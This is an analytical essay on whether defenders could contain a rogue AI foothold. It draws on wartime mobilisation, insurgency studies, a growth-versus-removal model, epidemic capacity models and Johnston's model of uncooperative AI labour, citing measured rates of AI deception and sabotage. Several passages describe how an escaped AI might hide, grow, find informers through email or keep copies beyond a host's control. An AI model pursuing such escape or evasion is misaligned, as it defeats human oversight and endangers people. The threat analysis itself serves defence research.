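Governments spend more on armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates that military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output and 6.9% of government spending. Very little of that would help find a rogue AI on rented chips. Intelligence agencies and military hackers might be able to search a cloud company's customer accounts, but conventional weapons such as tanks and submarines are no use for that.

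AI companies have disclosed little about how much staff time or computing power they give to safety and security. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control superhuman AI. In 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, people familiar with it told Fortune that it never received that much.

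Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's fixed allocation would have fallen from 20% of the company's computing power to 1.2% in two years, counting from the end of 2023, because the total grew 17-fold. A company that wants to keep *m* constant has to promise a share of its future computing power instead of a fixed amount.

### How fast countries have mobilised

Countries at war have committed far larger shares. The table shows military spending as a share of national income in the Second World War, as estimated by the economic historian Mark Harrison, and as a share of GDP for Ukraine. The months run from the triggering event to the middle of the later year, and are approximate because the spending figures are yearly averages.

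| Country | Before | After | Trigger | Months | Growth of a foothold that doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% (1939) | 44% (1940) | war with Germany, September 1939 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Soviet Union | 17% (1940) | 61% (1942) | German invasion, June 1941 | 12 | 16-fold |
| United States | 11% (1941) | 31% (1942) | attack on Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 7 | 5-fold |
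| United States | 11% (1941) | 42% (1943) | the same | 19 | 80-fold |
| Ukraine | 3% (2021) | 34% (2022) | Russia's full-scale invasion, February 2022 | 4 | 2.5-fold |

All four countries raised the share of income they committed from a low or moderate level to about a third or more within a year of the trigger. If the majority mobilised as slowly as the Soviet Union did, a 500-chip foothold that doubled every three months would have 8,000 chips by the time it faced the majority's full effort, a tiny share of the world's stock. If it doubled every month, it would have about 2 million, or 4% of that stock.

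Some of these increases exaggerate the extra effort. Soviet military spending rose about 2.4-fold between 1940 and 1942, but its share of output rose 3.6-fold because output fell by about a third as Germany overran the west of the country. Ukraine has had outside help. SIPRI puts its military spending in 2025 at $84.1 billion, or 40% of GDP and 63% of government spending. That year, its partners gave or lent it $52.2 billion to support the state budget.

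The table also leaves out the time before the trigger. The war in Europe had been going on for 27 months when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. American military spending rose from 2% of national income in 1940 to 11% in 1941, after Germany's defeat of France alarmed Congress. But in August 1941 the House of Representatives voted by a majority of only one to keep conscripts in the army for longer. The countries in the table also survived long enough to mobilise. Germany defeated Poland in about five weeks and France in about six, so neither could make much use of a year's head start in national income.

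Turning money into weapons takes time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory near Detroit in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944. According to SIPRI, the United States allocated $127 billion of extra defence funding for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025 but had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025.

Computing power is different because, if the software is ready, owners could in principle switch their chips from answering customers' questions to searching for intruders within days. One per cent of the projected world stock is 500,000 chips, a thousand times the foothold's 500. The wartime figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast computing power could be reassigned, though they may be a fair guide to how long governments and companies take to decide to reassign it.

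### Why defenders commit little beforehand

Security competes with an organisation's other spending. In 2025 its share of IT budgets fell by a percentage point, the first drop in five years, even though security budgets grew. IANS attributes this to faster growth in other IT spending, driven partly by investment in AI. The majority can thus lower its own *m* by buying more AI. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 press release, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed, and called for urgent investment.

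Free-riding also keeps spending down. Suppose a cloud company could spend $1 million on checking its customers' identities, which would save the company $600,000 in fraud and save everyone else $3 million. The company would lose $400,000 by running the checks, even though they would save $3.6 million in total. The economist Hal Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the outcome in such cases depends on how people's efforts combine. When safety depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. When it depends on the weakest member, everyone matches the effort of the party with the least to gain.

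Tracing a rogue foothold's payments depends on the defenders' combined effort, and a few large governments may end up doing most of the work. Keeping the foothold from renting chips depends on the weakest defender, because the foothold needs only one provider that doesn't check its customers.

States have the same difficulty. In 2014 the members of NATO agreed to spend at least 2% of GDP on their armed forces by 2024. SIPRI counts 23 of the 32 members at or above that level in 2025, and Germany passed it that year for the first time since 1990. The United States accounted for 60% of the alliance's spending. Free-riding only partly explains the low spending, since some governments thought an attack unlikely until Russia invaded Ukraine. In June 2025 the alliance set a new target of 5% by 2035, of which up to 1.5 points can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. Ukraine made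 a much larger change in under a year because it was itself under attack.

### What limits defenders afterwards

An attack can free up money for defence overnight, but trained staff would still be scarce. In the 2025 IANS survey, only 11% of security chiefs thought they had enough staff, and 53% called their teams somewhat or significantly understaffed. Steve Martano, a recruiter who contributed to the report, observed that companies often have money for tools but not for the people to use them fully. If every organisation tried to hire at once, much of the extra spending would go on higher salaries for the same experts. AI could relieve this shortage, and 91% of the executives in the 2026 survey thought it was making their teams more productive.

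Defenders also need authority to act. On 22 May 1940, as the German army advanced through France, Britain's Parliament passed a law in a single day that gave the government control over all persons and property. A majority made up of rival states and private companies has no parliament that could pass such a law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the first alarm, even though the company owned the machines its agents were running on.

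The remaining limit is how freely people let defensive AI act. In the National Cyber Security Centre's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the centre, quotes the hacker Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises Chismon's reasons. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, whereas a defender's AI often can't tell whether it has succeeded. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

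Requiring a person to approve each fix can cancel most of the majority's advantage in computing power. Suppose an AI finds 900 weaknesses a day and a person needs ten minutes to approve each fix. Ten people working eight hours can approve 480. The other 420 join a queue, and giving the AI more chips only makes the queue longer. But if the organisation lets the AI carry out the most easily reversed half of the fixes without approval, the same ten people can review the remaining 450.

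Chismon likewise advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and judging each kind of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon concedes that nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough to act on their own.

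### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers tested these defences in the autumn of 2026. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combined software built for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

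The programs worked faster than human attackers and searched more thoroughly. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The victims mostly lacked defences that already existed, such as deleting forgotten keys and protecting the interfaces through which programs exchange data. *m* was low even though defenders had the means to raise it and had been warned three months before the rise began.

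This evidence is limited because the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and it found these easy to detect. It warned that future programs might be stealthier. A rogue AI would probably try to be. "Good practice" is also a hard standard for the understaffed teams in the IANS survey to meet, because they have to find every forgotten key.

Defenders also detected the rise in attacks late. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. The two statements may refer to different measures, but they suggest that specialists took about two months to recognise a change they had been expecting.

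It is too early to know how far defenders will mobilise in response to the attacks. IANS published its 2026 budget figures in mid-September, before most of the attacks occurred. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that some large companies had already responded to the threat by significantly raising planned spending on AI models that detect vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how employees use AI.

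The standard of good practice is also rising. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), even though its designers had not planted a flaw in it. On 1 December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. An organisation that patches monthly might have withstood the autumn's attacks but could still fall to attacks that use the next generation of models.

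### When a small effort is enough

The majority may not need a large *m* if protecting additional machines costs little. A programmer writes a patch once, and millions of computers can install it automatically. If finding and fixing a flaw costs $100,000 and ten million machines receive the patch, the cost is one cent per machine. An attacker, however, has to do at least some separate work on each target.

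AI is already making the first step easier. In the speech Martin reported on 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of Linux had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, based on work with the NCSC, describes using AI to strengthen systems in advance and to detect threats better.

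A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, treats the automated hacking tools of the 2000s, such as Metasploit, as a precedent for AI. Attackers used these tools, but serious defenders also adopted them to test their own systems. According to the commentary, AI will probably follow the same course after a period in which some organisations are exposed. That period matters more against a rogue AI than against ordinary criminals, because a foothold established then could remain after the flaws were fixed.

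Patches that take few resources also have to reach nearly every server. The smaller Qwen model in Palisade's tests succeeded in a third of its attempts. Suppose each copy lasts ten days, chooses servers at random, and spends an hour on each, even the patched ones. The number of copies then grows if more than about 0.4% of attempts succeed. With 90% of servers patched, 3.3% of attempts would succeed, and the number of copies would double about once a day. The copies would die out only if patches covered about 98.7% of servers.

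The last few per cent of vulnerable machines are the hardest to secure. They include machines that nobody maintains and machines that can't stop for an update, like many of those that still carried the Conficker worm six years after its release. Spending ten times as much on new patches would not help these machines, but requiring manufacturers to turn on automatic updates by default might help a great deal, at little cost to the defenders.

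Automatic updates are also risky because a company that installs every update within hours will install a faulty or malicious one just as quickly. This happened to CrowdStrike's customers with a faulty update in 2024. Software makers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small group of machines first, but every hour of testing gives attackers another hour to exploit the flaw that the update fixes.

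Patching also mainly keeps the foothold from breaking into new machines. It doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and it has no effect on a foothold that rents its chips with stolen money. Taking those chips away requires investigators who can follow payments and companies willing to close accounts, both of which are harder to copy than a patch.

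## Why some small insurgencies grow and most do not

Governments that fight insurgents also face an opponent that is far weaker than they are but hard to find. An insurgency is a campaign in which small, lightly armed bands fight a state, usually from bases in the countryside. Fearon and Laitin (2003) point out in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* that even a weak government could easily destroy such a band if it knew who the members were and where they were hiding. Many wars that killed thousands of civilians involved only a few hundred or a few thousand active rebels.

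In the summer of 1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against a Cuban army of 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers, roughly the 1% starting point in Christiano's thought experiment. He won within about six months. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's RAND study of 89 insurgencies, cites an estimate that all the Latin American uprisings that followed Castro's model failed, and that even their names have been forgotten.

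### Groups that never enter the records

In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), the political scientist Janet Lewis tried to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including forgotten ones. She counted 16. None overthrew the government, but four became serious threats to it, including the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which survived for more than two decades. The other 12 never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two.

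Standard data sets leave out many small insurgencies, so they can overstate how often insurgencies become dangerous. Most studies of how civil wars begin use the UCDP/PRIO data set, which includes a conflict only if it killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. UCDP/PRIO lists seven of the 16 Ugandan groups. If those seven include all four serious threats, 57% of the recorded groups became dangerous, compared with 25% of all groups. Correlates of War, another common data set, lists only the LRA, which would make the rate 100%.

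The pattern extends beyond Uganda. Lewis identified 83 armed groups that operated in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, but only 32% of them appear in the UCDP/PRIO data, according to Gjerløw's review of her book.

The 89 insurgencies in the RAND study had to meet a much higher threshold of at least 1,000 deaths. Insurgents won 26, governments won 28, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were ongoing in 2010, so insurgents won 36% of the conflicts that had ended. If these 89 were only 32% of all the groups that formed, and the missing groups all failed, there would be about 190 more failures and the insurgents' success rate would fall to about 10%. This estimate is rough because it applies a percentage from one part of Africa to the whole world, but the higher threshold suggests that the true rate is even lower.

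The records also start late. The LRA formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates its conflict from 1993, so the data leave out the group's first five years, when it was easiest to stop.

A list of AI incidents could mislead people in the same way. If it left out every escape that failed within a day, each escape would look more dangerous than it was. But the list would also undercount the escapes, and with enough attempts even a 10% success rate makes at least one success likely.

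### Poor states and rough ground

Fearon and Laitin looked for the conditions that let rebels survive. They compared 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, a period with 127 civil wars. They estimated how the risk of civil war changed when one condition varied and the others stayed at typical values.

| Country | Chance that a civil war starts within ten years |
|---|---|
| Poor ($573 per person, in 1985 dollars) | 18% |
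| Middling ($1,995) | 11% |
| Rich ($9,505) | 1% |
| No mountains | 6.5% |
| About half mountainous | 13.2% |

The odds of war were also about five times higher in a country's first two years of independence, when its army and police were new. Ethnic diversity, lack of democracy and income inequality made no clear difference once Fearon and Laitin allowed for income. They concluded that grievances are too common to explain where wars break out, and that rebels manage to start wars where the state is too weak to find them.

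Other researchers dispute parts of this. Bleaney and Dimico, in *Incidence, Onset and Duration of Civil Wars*, agree that poverty and mountains matter but find that ethnic diversity does too. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* reports that the worldwide effect of income disappears after accounting for fixed differences between countries and global changes from year to year, though it remains in sub-Saharan Africa. Poor countries may therefore have more wars for reasons largely unrelated to income.

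How far the finding applies to AI depends on why poverty matters. Poor states have weak police forces, which would help a rogue AI as well as insurgents. But poverty also makes it easier to recruit young men who have few other ways to earn a living, and an AI that can copy itself doesn't need them. Fearon and Laitin favour the first explanation, partly because income predicts war better than the share of young men or the level of schooling does. They admit that this doesn't settle the question.

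### Sanctuary and sponsors

Rebels can also hide in a neighbouring country. The political scientist Idean Salehyan argues that borders protect them because a government's soldiers and police usually can't cross without risking a war with the neighbour. Connable and Libicki compared how insurgents fared with and without such sanctuary, and with different kinds of outside support.

| What the insurgents had | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed or ongoing |
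|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Sanctuary in a country that couldn't keep them out | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Sanctuary from a willing host | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Support only from groups other than states | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Support from a state, later withdrawn | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Support from a state that continued | 19 | 3 | 10 |

Insurgents whose state sponsors kept supporting them won 19 of the 22 conflicts that produced a clear winner. Those with no outside support won one of 13. An earlier RAND study by Daniel Byman and colleagues helps explain why states matter so much. It rated states as significant sources of money, weapons, training and safe haven, whereas emigrant communities mattered mainly for money.

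These counts probably exaggerate the effect of support, because governments prefer to back rebels who look likely to win, and they abandon those who are losing. Sanctuary and support also tend to come together, since a willing host often supplies weapons. Connable and Libicki suspect that sanctuary is partly a sign of this wider help, because rebels whose hosts merely failed to keep them out did no better than average.

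The Greek civil war shows how hard it is to separate the causes of an insurgency's defeat. The Communist rebels relied on bases and supplies in Yugoslavia until its leader, Tito, closed the border in July 1949, and they lost within months. But by then the Greek army had grown to nearly 200,000 soldiers and had a better commander. The rebels had also made themselves easier to attack by trying to hold ground with about 20,000 light infantry.

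Having many sponsors does not make up for lacking a reliable one. The Angolan rebel movement UNITA received money or weapons from at least a dozen governments between the 1960s and 2002. Most of these governments lost interest within a few years, and UNITA never took the capital.

For a rogue AI, sanctuary could mean a country whose authorities refuse to cooperate with investigators, or machines that nobody inspects. Whether the host is willing probably matters here too. A neglected server offers only a place to hide, but a government that wanted to use the AI against its rivals could supply electricity, new chips and legal protection. That government would also have more power over the AI than Tito had over the Greek rebels, who could retreat to Albania with their weapons. It could switch off every copy in a building it controlled, so a cautious AI would keep copies elsewhere.

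### Whether reprisals create recruits

Governments can make an insurgency grow by attacking it carelessly. If a raid removes five rebels but angers six villagers into joining, the group ends up larger. Fearon and Laitin argue that weak states tend to retaliate brutally and indiscriminately and that this drives local people into rebel forces, but they don't test this directly. Two later studies tested the effects of indiscriminate attacks and came to opposite conclusions.

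In 2011 Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas published a study of American bombing in the Vietnam War, using American military ratings of who controlled each hamlet in South Vietnam in 1969. They found that bombing shifted hamlets towards control by the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, even after accounting for aircraft tending to bomb places where the Vietcong were already strong.

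A 2009 study by Jason Lyall had found the reverse in Chechnya. He compared villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it didn't shell. Soldiers often fired more or less at random, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others.

The studies measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lyall counted attacks, and a village can become quieter because the rebels have left or because they control it so firmly that they have nobody there to fight. The rebels' strength may also matter. The Vietcong had an organisation in the countryside that could protect angry villagers and give them work to do. Chechen rebels were losing ground in the period Lyall studied, so a villager who wanted revenge had a weaker organisation to join, and others may have pressed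 the rebels to stay away to avoid more shelling. If this explanation is right, reprisals help an insurgency most when it is already well organised.

Insurgents can drive people away in the same way. Among the conflicts in the RAND data with a clear winner, insurgents who used terror indiscriminately won 5 of 16, while those who chose their targets carefully won 14 of 22.

Careless action against a rogue AI could make people less willing to help defenders, even though it wouldn't directly create more copies of the AI. If cloud companies closed thousands of innocent customers' accounts, some customers would move to providers that vet customers less, and owners who feared losing their machines might not report a break-in.

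### Stopping a group before it has a base

Lewis argues that a new rebel group survives mainly by keeping its members' names and location secret. The group has few weapons, so even a weak state can destroy it once it has this information. People who live nearby usually learn something about the group, and only a few of them need to inform the authorities to expose it.

Suppose 200 villagers know about a group and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each villager's chance falls to 0.1%, the chance that the group stays secret rises to 82%. New rebels therefore work hard on their reputation. The Lord's Resistance Army, which later abducted tens of thousands of children, tried in its earliest days to win people over with songs and friendly conversation. Groups also look for small, easy victories that will start rumours about their strength.

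Whether the rumours work depends on who passes them on. *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (Larson and Lewis, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show how the structure of trust networks can determine whether a group becomes viable. In her book, Lewis finds that Ugandan groups started in both ethnically mixed and uniform areas, but only those in uniform areas were likely to last. She attributes this to family ties, which spread favourable rumours throughout uniform areas. In mixed areas, the rumours spread less well and more people informed on the groups.

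At this stage, the government can easily get information from villagers because the rebels can't yet find out who has talked, so they can't credibly threaten informers. That changes once the rebels have their own network in the villages. Fearon and Laitin describe civilians caught between a government that uses violence to get information and rebels who use it to punish informers. Soldiers then have to tell rebels from other villagers without much help, and even rich armies have failed at this.

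Failing to stop an insurgency early can lead to a long and destructive war. The war between the LRA and the Ugandan government displaced an estimated 1.8 million people. The median insurgency in the RAND study lasted ten years, and a government fighting one has to mobilise an army when a few informers and police officers might have been enough at the start. Lewis quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin as saying that stopping the first few cells of the Irish Republican Army might have prevented 25 years of violence in Northern Ireland. Such claims are hard to check, because nobody knows which of the groups that failed early would otherwise have grown.

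The people best placed to notice a new AI foothold are cloud company staff, bank employees and the owners of machines it has broken into. Other AI systems might notice it too. But a report is useful only if it reaches somebody who will act on it. The period when people can report a foothold at little risk might also be shorter than it is with human rebels, because an AI that can read a company's email could discover almost immediately who had reported it.

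### Copies instead of recruits

The greatest difference between an insurgency and a rogue AI is that the AI doesn't have to persuade its copies to join. Rebels need time to win each recruit's trust, and any recruit may be an informer. An AI with enough chips can add a thousand copies that already share its aims. Its growth depends on getting hardware, so a government can't slow it by offering people better jobs or political reforms. Converting another AI system, by retraining it or feeding it false instructions, is more like recruitment because the attempt may fail and alert the system's owner.

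Copies of a rogue AI are also unlikely to desert. Connable and Libicki treat a rise in desertions and defections as one of the best signs that a side is losing, and governments have often encouraged them with amnesties. Defenders who capture a copy might still learn a great deal from it, since it may know the same passwords and plans as the others. Copies need no persuasion, but they may still need a critical population if they can only break into new machines by working together.

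Insurgents rarely need to become larger than the state. Castro's 300 fighters beat the Cuban army in a few well-publicised battles after the United States had withdrawn its support from the government, and the soldiers then deserted or changed sides in large numbers. In the RAND study, the insurgents' military competence made little difference to whether they won. Among conflicts with a clear winner, the most competent groups won four of ten and the least competent won four of eight, often because the governments they fought were just as weak.

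Some of the insurgents' opponents could also withdraw to their own country. Seven of the conflicts were struggles against colonial or white-minority rule in sub-Saharan Africa, and the insurgents won six of them. Portugal could leave Angola and remain a country, but humanity has nowhere to withdraw to, so people would have more reason to keep fighting a rogue AI. They would also have less reason to change sides than Cuban soldiers did, unless the AI offered some of them power over the rest.

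## Growth, mobilisation and delay in one model

Even a united majority can lose to a small foothold if the majority responds too late or commits too little. A single equation combining growth, delay and mobilisation can show how long the majority can wait and still win.

Let *x* be the number of chips the foothold holds. It starts at *x*₀ and grows at rate *r*. Defenders remove nothing during the total delay *T*, which is the detection lag plus the response lag, so the foothold reaches *x*₀ exp(*rT*). The majority holds *A* chips and commits a fraction *m* of them, along with the staff and money needed to use them. Each committed chip lets defenders remove up to *k* rogue chips a month. Once they start,

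*dx/dt* = *rx* − *kmA*.

The foothold shrinks only if removals exceed growth, which gives the containment condition:

*x* < *kmA*/*r*.

The longest delay the majority can tolerate is the time the foothold takes to reach that limit:

*T*\* = (1/*r*) · ln(*kmA*/(*rx*₀)).

Suppose the majority has 50 million chips, roughly the projected world total, and the foothold starts with 50, or one millionth as many. The foothold doubles every month, so *r* is 0.69. Let *k* be 1 a month. If *m* is 1%, defenders can remove 500,000 chips a month. The foothold grows that fast once it holds about 720,000 chips, which takes 13.8 months. If *m* is 0.1%, the limit is 72,000 chips and the deadline is 10.5 months.

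Small differences in timing matter a lot near the deadline. With *m* at 1%, defenders who start a week before the deadline eliminate the foothold in less than three months. If they start a week after it, the foothold has 8.7 million chips six months later, even though they remove 500,000 a month throughout.

Investigators have seen delays close to these deadlines. A foothold that stayed hidden for about 13 months, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, would leave defenders about three weeks to mobilise 1% of their resources. If they could mobilise only 0.1%, they would already be too late.

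### More effort or slower growth

Because *m* is inside the logarithm, a tenfold rise in mobilisation extends the deadline by only 3.3 doubling times, or 3.3 months in this example. Starting one month sooner helps as much as doubling the effort. Even if the majority committed everything it had, the deadline would be only 20.5 months. By then the foothold would hold more chips than the majority, which is far outside the range where the model makes sense.

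The growth rate has a larger effect because it divides the whole expression. If the foothold doubles every two months instead of every month, the deadline moves from 13.8 months to 29.6. The deadline slightly more than doubles because defenders can also handle twice as many chips when each chip adds new ones half as fast. Identity checks on people who rent chips may therefore help more than a much larger investigation team.

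Nobody has measured *k*, but errors in it affect the deadline no more than errors in *m*. If each committed chip removed only a tenth as many rogue chips, the deadline would again fall from 13.8 months to 10.5.

### Removal that rises with the foothold

The model assumes that defenders have a fixed capacity. That is a reasonable description of investigators who work through cases one at a time. But a security program installed on every computer checks each one separately, so removals rise with the number of infected machines. If defenders remove each copy at a fixed rate *d*, the equation becomes

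*dx/dt* = (*r* − *d*)*x*.

Now the foothold shrinks whenever *d* is greater than *r*, whether it has 50 copies or 5 million. Delay still gives the foothold time to do harm and lengthens the clean-up, but there is no deadline after which containment fails.

Real defences often behave like the second equation against a small opponent and like the first against a large one. De Boer, Schooley and Perelson (2026), in *Towards modeling phage therapy*, describe how neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, fight bacteria. If *B* is the number of bacteria, *N* the number of neutrophils and *c* their killing rate, then

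*dB/dt* = *rB* − *cNB*/(1 + *B*/*h*).

When *B* is far below *h*, each bacterium dies at the rate *cN*. When *B* is far above *h*, the neutrophils are working as fast as they can, and total killing levels off at *cNh*. The body therefore has to meet two conditions. *cN* must exceed *r*, or even the smallest infection will grow. The infection must also be smaller than

*h*(*cN*/*r* − 1).

In experiments, mice controlled lung infections that started below about 10 million bacteria per gram of tissue, but infections that started larger grew unchecked. In a model fitted to such data, the limit is 67 million when neutrophils reach their maximum, about nine times their resting number. At the resting number, they kill too slowly to shrink an infection of any size.

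Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, can rescue a mouse whose infection is above the limit. In the simulations that de Boer and colleagues reproduce, phages reduced the infection until the neutrophils could clear it. The same dose failed when the neutrophils couldn't multiply. Temporarily shutting down suspicious accounts could similarly reduce a rogue AI's foothold, but investigators would still have to be ready to deal with what remained.

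Malka, Shochat and Rom-Kedar (2010), in *Bistability and Bacterial Infections*, studied patients who can't raise their neutrophil count, such as people undergoing chemotherapy. In their mathematical model, either every infection ends the same way whatever its starting size, or the starting size decides the outcome.

### When defenders run out of capacity

COVID-19 models show how abruptly a defence can fail when it reaches its limit. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, simulated a population of 10 million with 1,000 tests available a day. Testing and quarantine stopped outbreaks whose reproduction number without those measures was below about 2.5. Just above that value, about half the population eventually caught the disease.

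The outbreak grew slowly until suspected cases outnumbered tests. Infected people then waited longer for a test and infected more people while they waited, so growth became faster than exponential. Scarselli and colleagues found a similar acceleration in Italy's second wave, while the share of tests that came back positive was rising. A growing backlog would be a comparable warning for investigators hunting a rogue AI.

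*The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) found separate tipping points for growth and capacity in a model based on Germany. Tracing failed if undetected patients each infected more than about 1.9 others, or if there were more new cases than tracers could handle. A sudden influx of 4,000 infected travellers caused no lasting outbreak when tracers could handle 718 new cases a day, but it overwhelmed tracing when the limit was 470. Smaller influxes every three months were manageable at first, but the third pushed cases beyond the tracers' capacity because cases hadn't returned to their old level between influxes.

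Defenders can also protect their capacity by reducing the number of new cases. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* considers 100 tracing teams that each need two days per case, so together they can handle 50 cases a day.

In that paper's baseline, 80 cases arrive each day, so the teams fall steadily further behind. If border controls cut arrivals to 40, the same teams can keep up. Preventing escapes from AI companies would likewise give investigators more time for the footholds that do appear.

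### Growth of the majority, jumps and critical populations

The table shows how three complications change the longest tolerable delay in the 50-chip example.

| Change to the example | Deadline if *m* is 1% | Deadline if *m* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.8 months | 10.5 months |
| majority doubles every nine months | 15.5 months | 11.8 months |
| foothold gains a thousandfold in one event | 3.9 months | 0.5 months |
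| foothold needs 463 units to grow | none, it dies out | none, it dies out |

Growth of the majority extends the deadline by less than two months, and only if defenders keep committing the same fraction. In the formula, *r* − *g* from the share equation then replaces the *r* outside the logarithm. If the defence team stays the same size while the rest of the industry grows, the deadline doesn't change.

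If a thousandfold gain, like those in the jump model, comes after the new deadline of 3.9 months, containment fails immediately. Without the jump, defenders who planned to start after a year would have had nearly two months to spare.

The last row uses the threshold from Crawley and Tanaka's worked example and assumes that each unit needs one chip, which puts the threshold at 463 units. Fifty units are too few to sustain themselves, so they disappear even if defenders do nothing, but a tenfold gain would take them past the threshold. Defenders facing a larger foothold of this kind would only have to cut it below 463 units, after which it would shrink even if they missed some copies.

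### Misbehaviour passed on through AI development

The majority's own AI systems could also become less trustworthy without any of them escaping. David Johnston modelled this possibility in 2026 for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. His model of "AI governability" follows the AI labour that goes into building more AI. Cooperative labour supports human oversight, uncooperative labour undermines it, and each tends to produce AI systems that behave the same way. Johnston counts by task, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks is 5% uncooperative.

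The share of AI labour that is uncooperative, *q*, starts at 5%. Its course depends mainly on these quantities:

- *ℓ* is leakage, the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI, through oversights or poor understanding. Johnston estimates it at 6.2%.
- *v* is relative reproduction, which measures how effectively uncooperative labour produces more of itself compared with cooperative labour. He sets it at 1, partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption.
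- *O* is detect-and-fix coverage, the fraction of uncooperative work that developers have both found and fixed. It starts at about 28%.
- Evasion is everything that makes misbehaviour harder to observe, and it lowers *O*. Uncooperative AI produces some of it deliberately. The rest arises because larger and more automated systems are harder to inspect.

Once AI does nearly all the work, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

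(1 − *O*) · (*ℓ*(1 − *q*) + *vq*).

Dividing this by all new labour gives the value that *q* moves towards. The model measures time in doublings of AI labour, so with faster AI progress the same path takes less calendar time.

On the central estimates, *q* settles at about 25%, because at that level the equation returns the same share. Out of 100 units of labour, the 75 cooperative units leak 4.7 units and the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, which makes 29.7 uncooperative units. Coverage has fallen to about 19% by then, because a larger uncooperative pool produces more evasion, so 24.1 of those units escape correction. Some fixes discard work instead of improving it, which reduces total output to about 96 units, so the uncooperative share is still about 25%.

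The main source of new uncooperative labour changes over time. At the start, when humans do five times as much development work as AI, 88% of it comes from leakage. By the settling point, uncooperative labour reproducing itself accounts for 84%. Johnston therefore expects the trend in observed misbehaviour to bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work.

### Where the numbers come from

The 5% starting figure combines measurements with a guess. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 4.8% of an older model's production traffic and 1.6% of a newer one's. Google DeepMind's Gemini models committed sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, though the rate fell to a fraction of a percent when the tasks were more realistic. Johnston used these figures to set the observed rate at 2.5%, then doubled it to 5% by assuming that developers observe half of all misbehaviour.

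He estimated the speed of fixing from five of Anthropic's model reports, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. He chose the leakage rate so that today's 5% would be roughly stable. For evasion he relied only on a judgement that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as productive at hiding as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring.

### What moves the settling point

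Johnston treats any share above 10% as high risk, a line he calls somewhat arbitrary. This table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| none | about 25% |
| leakage falls by half | about 10% or less |
| uncooperative labour reproduces over 30% less effectively | under 10% |
| monitoring effort triples | about 10% or less |
| developers fix known problems six times as fast | about 10% or less |
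| only a tenth of misbehaviour can propagate itself | about 1.5% |
| uncooperative labour reproduces 3% to 4% more effectively | close to 100% |

In the model, even an extremely high rate of fixing leaves about 8% of labour uncooperative, because developers can't fix problems they haven't observed. A rate below the central estimate leads to dominance.

On the central path, a company's share of uncooperative systems drifts towards 25% in the long run, whatever share it starts with, if leakage, reproduction and monitoring stay the same.

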